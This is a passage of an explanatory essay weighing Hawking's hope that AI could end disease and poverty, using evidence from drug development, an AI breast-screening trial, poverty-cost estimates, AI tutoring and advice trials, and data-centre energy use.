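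Research that covers earlier years does not support the complaint either. Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, found no support for the claim that the media were biased against AI. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles published by ten technology sites between 2006 and July 2024. It found a generally positive tone, although both positive and negative language had increased since 2022. Technology sites may well be friendlier to AI than newspapers. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that the tone was cautious but became more positive when only developers or vendors were talking about their own tools.

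Some critics think journalists have not been critical enough of AI. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that research gives this complaint some support, though it acknowledges that some articles carry a picture from a Terminator film and that people in the industry complain in private about an obsession with "killer robots".

Most of these studies rated whole articles, which makes them a poor test of headlines, and it was the headlines that left out Hawking's hopes for AI. The few results on headlines are somewhat more negative. *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines* found that headlines in popular American outlets, on all subjects, grew more negative between 2000 and 2019, and that headlines expressing fear became more common. For AI in particular, *The guarded engagement loop* cites a large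 international study in which most headlines were neutral and more were negative than positive. Headlines about the Cambridge speech were more dramatic, as one would expect, since Hawking himself had said AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

Headlines matter more when fewer people read the article. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, Sundar and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020, and found that people had shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them. According to Sundar's university, Penn State, the data covered links that American users had shared more than 100 times, and people shared political material unread more often than neutral material. The figure for a story about a physicist's speech may therefore be lower. Someone who shared the Cambridge story after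 seeing only the headline and summary could have learned that Hawking had mentioned disease and poverty from The Independent, if the subheading was showing, but not from The Guardian, which quoted the full passage further down.

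## What ending disease and poverty would take, and what AI has done so far

By December 2026, AI had helped radiologists find more breast cancers and had played some part in designing a promising psoriasis pill, but nobody had used it to eradicate a disease. About 811 million people still lived in extreme poverty. These ten years of modest results help show which parts of the work AI can speed up. They don't prove Hawking wrong, because he stated an aim and gave no date.

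### What eradication means

Controlling an infectious disease means keeping cases in a country down to an acceptable level, which takes continuous effort. Eradicating it means that no cases are left anywhere, so vaccination and other measures can stop. People have eradicated two diseases: smallpox, which the World Health Assembly declared eradicated in 1980, and rinderpest, a disease of cattle, which was declared eradicated in 2011.

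Smallpox was an unusually good target for eradication because it infected only humans and nearly always caused a visible rash, so health workers could find every case. Vaccination can't eradicate tetanus, because the bacteria live in soil. Guinea worm disease, which people catch from drinking water, may be the next disease eradicated. It fell from roughly 3.5 million cases a year in the mid-1980s to 15 in 2024 without a vaccine or a medicine. Cases fell mainly because health workers persuaded villagers to filter their water and keep infected people out of ponds, so faster drug discovery would have made little difference.

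The word "eradicate" does not fit cancer or ageing. Cancers start in a patient's own cells, so there is usually no germ to eliminate, and new cases would keep appearing even if doctors could cure every one. Cervical cancer is a partial exception, since a virus causes nearly all of it and a vaccine exists. On a strict reading, nobody can eradicate disease in general. Hawking used the word loosely, and a fairer test of his hope is whether most diseases become preventable or treatable and whether the treatment reaches the people who need it.

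### From a molecule to a patient

For a new medicine to help anyone, researchers have to find a molecule, test it in people and get it approved by a regulator, and health services have to pay for it and deliver it. AI has contributed most clearly to finding molecules.

Zasocitinib, a once-daily psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is probably the furthest along in development of the drugs that people credit to AI. *Takeda to seek approval of plaque psoriasis pill* (Beaney, 2025) describes two Phase III trials, the large final tests before approval. Researchers randomly assigned adults with moderate-to-severe psoriasis to zasocitinib, a placebo or an existing drug, without telling patients or doctors which. After 16 weeks, more than half of those on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, and about 30% had completely clear skin, according to the healthcare journal AJMC (2025).

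Takeda also compared the pill directly with Sotyktu, a rival that blocks the same protein. At week 16, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 14% on Sotyktu. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives these figures and reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has begun a priority review, with a decision due in mid-March 2027.

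It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. World Pharma Today describes the pill as developed using AI, while pharmaphorum doesn't mention AI. The companies that designed the molecule, Nimbus and Schrödinger, relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind to proteins, supported by machine learning. Sotyktu, which has the same target, had been on sale since 2022. AI may have helped chemists make a better drug against a known target, which is valuable but much less than discovering a cure.

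The later steps have gone at an ordinary pace. Takeda announced its Phase III results in December 2025, and a decision will come about 15 months after that, even with priority review. Software can't shorten a trial that has to check patients' skin after 16 weeks of treatment. Patients take the pill every day, so a successful drug would control psoriasis better but not end it.

### AI in breast screening

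Breast screening offers better evidence, because researchers have tested AI there in routine care. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether software could take over some of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

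The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after radiologists have seen nothing wrong. These are often the more dangerous cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI, 12% fewer than the 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show only that AI was not more than 20% worse, and they narrowly did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by reporting the 12% as a plain reduction.

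The result for cancers found at screening is firmer. Radiologists with AI caught 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%), compared with 262 of 355 (73.8%) for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Most of that improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found, and little from the 11 fewer missed. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so some of the extra ones were probably tumours that radiologists would otherwise have found at a later screening, or that would never have caused harm. But the improvement appeared for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began, which makes it less likely that the software mostly found harmless growths.

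The clearest gain, shown in interim results, was a 44% cut in radiologists' reading work, which matters where radiologists are scarce. Gommers told ecancer that the study does not support replacing radiologists, since at least one still reads every scan. The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists, and this analysis does not include deaths as an outcome.

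Moving such a system to another hospital takes further work. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it alongside live screening at 12 sites, without letting it influence care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the threshold for flagging a case.

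### What ending extreme poverty would cost

The World Bank (2026) counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 dollars, adjusted for local prices. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts the number below that line at 811 million in 2026, or one in ten people. The number was around 2.3 billion in 1990, but progress has nearly stopped, which the Bank blames on slow growth, debt, the pandemic, conflict and extreme weather. Without stronger growth, it expects more people to be extremely poor in 2030 than now.

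One can estimate the size of the problem from two numbers. The average person in extreme poverty consumes about $1.95 a day, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, which is $1.05 short of the line. Making up the difference for everyone for a year would take:

811 million × $1.05 × 365 ≈ $311 billion

These are price-adjusted dollars, so each buys what a dollar would buy in the United States. Food and rent are cheaper in poor countries, so the cost in ordinary dollars would be considerably smaller. The sum is also calculated as if someone knew exactly how much each household lacks, which nobody does.

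*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) estimates that bringing the world's extreme poverty rate down to 1% would cost $304 billion a year in ordinary dollars, or 0.28% of world output. Household surveys typically reach between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people, so governments have to guess who is poor from things they can check, such as what a house is made of. The researchers applied machine learning to surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people, to work out from such clues how much to pay each household.

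This figure is close to the $311 billion above only by coincidence. The study uses ordinary dollars and includes the money that goes to the wrong households, and its main estimate uses the Bank's older, lower line of $2.15. With perfect information, closing the gap to that line would take 0.08% of world output. Switching to the $3.00 line raised the cost in the 34 countries by 64%. If the same were true everywhere, the cost would be about $500 billion a year, under half of one percent of world output.

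Machine learning is modestly useful here. In the 34 countries, targeted payments would cost about a fifth as much as paying everyone an income equal to the poverty line. The estimates exclude administrative costs, which the researchers expect to be small. The payments would have to continue for as long as people would be poor without them.

### Hawking's answer about sharing the wealth

In 2015, a Reddit user asked Hawking whether automation would put people out of work. Hawking replied that if machines produced everything, the outcome would depend on how the wealth was distributed. Everyone could live in comfort without working if the wealth was shared, but most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners lobbied successfully against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

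The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty several times over without AI, and it hasn't done so, which supports his main point. More wealth from machines would not reach a farmer in Niger unless somebody arranged for it to. The World Bank's consumption figures also seem to support him, though they exaggerate his case. Between 1990 and 2026, average consumption rose by about 70% worldwide but by only 10% among people in extreme poverty, partly because anyone who escapes poverty drops out of the second group.

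Hawking's answer leaves out that most people who escaped poverty did so without machine owners handing over their profits. The World Bank's *Poverty* page attributes the fall in poverty since 1990 largely to broad economic growth in East and South Asia. The Bank now looks to better-paid work to reduce poverty further, and estimates that raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who are not poor could cut it by nearly half. Hawking was describing a future in which machines do all the work, so people could not escape poverty that way. Until then, whether AI makes poor people's own work more productive matters at least as much as whether machine owners share their profits.

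### Who gained least from AI help

In late 2025, Google and the organisation Fab AI tested Google's Gemini as an AI tutor in mathematics classes in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone. The trial, described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covered 1,763 students in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Half of the classrooms were assigned at random to use Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, with students working in pairs that shared a device. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside company wrote the tests.

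Students in the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Taken at face value, the estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for a student who started one below. Google acknowledged that this pattern is common in educational technology and contrary to what it wanted. It also stressed that teachers had planned and led the lessons, so the result isn't evidence for giving students tablets and leaving them to work alone.

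An earlier trial in Kenya had a similar pattern, with a worse result for the weakest performers. Researchers recruited 640 small business owners in 2023 and gave half of them an adviser built on OpenAI's GPT-4 through WhatsApp, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no clear effect on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by just over 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different parts of it to follow and carried it out differently.

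Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and newer ones might give users fewer bad suggestions to choose from. But neither trial followed people long enough to see whether AI lifted anyone out of poverty, and both reached people who already had a school place or a business. The poorest students are also the least likely to get the tutor. Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, on a World Bank report, notes that nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access.

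### Repairing nature

Hawking also hoped that AI might help undo some of the damage industrialisation had done to nature. So far, AI's harm to the environment is easier to measure than its benefits. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. In November 2026, it projected that their use would reach 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase.

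In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the agency also estimated that wide adoption of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut emissions in 2035 by about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or around 5% of the energy sector's total. If each kilowatt-hour causes about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, near the recent world average, a thousand terawatt-hours would cause about 400 million tonnes, less than a third of the possible saving.

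AI's projected emissions savings are much larger than the emissions from its data centres, but the savings are less likely to happen. Companies are already building the data centres, whereas the savings depend on thousands of firms and governments adopting the tools, and the agency saw no momentum towards that in 2025. Hawking spoke of undoing damage already done, but even the full saving in 2035 would only slow new damage.

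Hawking's hopes for nature and for the poor conflict less than one might expect. The World Bank estimates that the growth needed to end extreme poverty would add less than 5% to global emissions.

### How fast the benefits could arrive

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known case for rapid success in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, that a few very good researchers make and that others could often have made years earlier. If a lack of talent limits the pace of discovery, millions of AI researchers could make such discoveries perhaps ten times as fast. He concluded that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, enough to prevent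 or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and eliminate most cancer.

Amodei anticipated the objection that clinical trials are slow. He wrote that this is largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect a small effect, and that a drug that clearly works can get through trials much faster. He was less confident about poverty, where human constraints matter more. He sells AI, so he has an interest in optimism, though his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* was mostly about the dangers people would have to get through first.

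Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt the effects will come so quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving fast, but they think people and organisations determine how quickly it changes anything. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Medicine falls between the two, because researchers can check whether a drug works, but only by giving it to patients and waiting.

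The history of smallpox supports them. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the disease survived for another 180 years. Better technology helped towards the end, including a freeze-dried vaccine that kept in hot climates. But the last natural case came only ten years after the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, which suggests that organisation had been the larger obstacle. Extreme poverty is an even clearer case, because the money exists and the difficulty is agreeing to spend it and getting it to the right people.

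The Covid-19 pandemic provides some evidence for each side. Regulators authorised the first vaccines less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, which broadly fits Amodei's argument about effective drugs. But at the end of 2021, only about one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

There is less evidence from AI itself. Zasocitinib's slow path to approval fits the view that institutions set the pace, but the drug is only a moderate improvement for a condition doctors can already treat, and Amodei's argument is about drugs that work far better. His five-to-ten-year forecast about disease also starts only when AI reaches the level he described. He thought that could happen as early as 2026, so the forecast could not be proved wrong before the 2030s.
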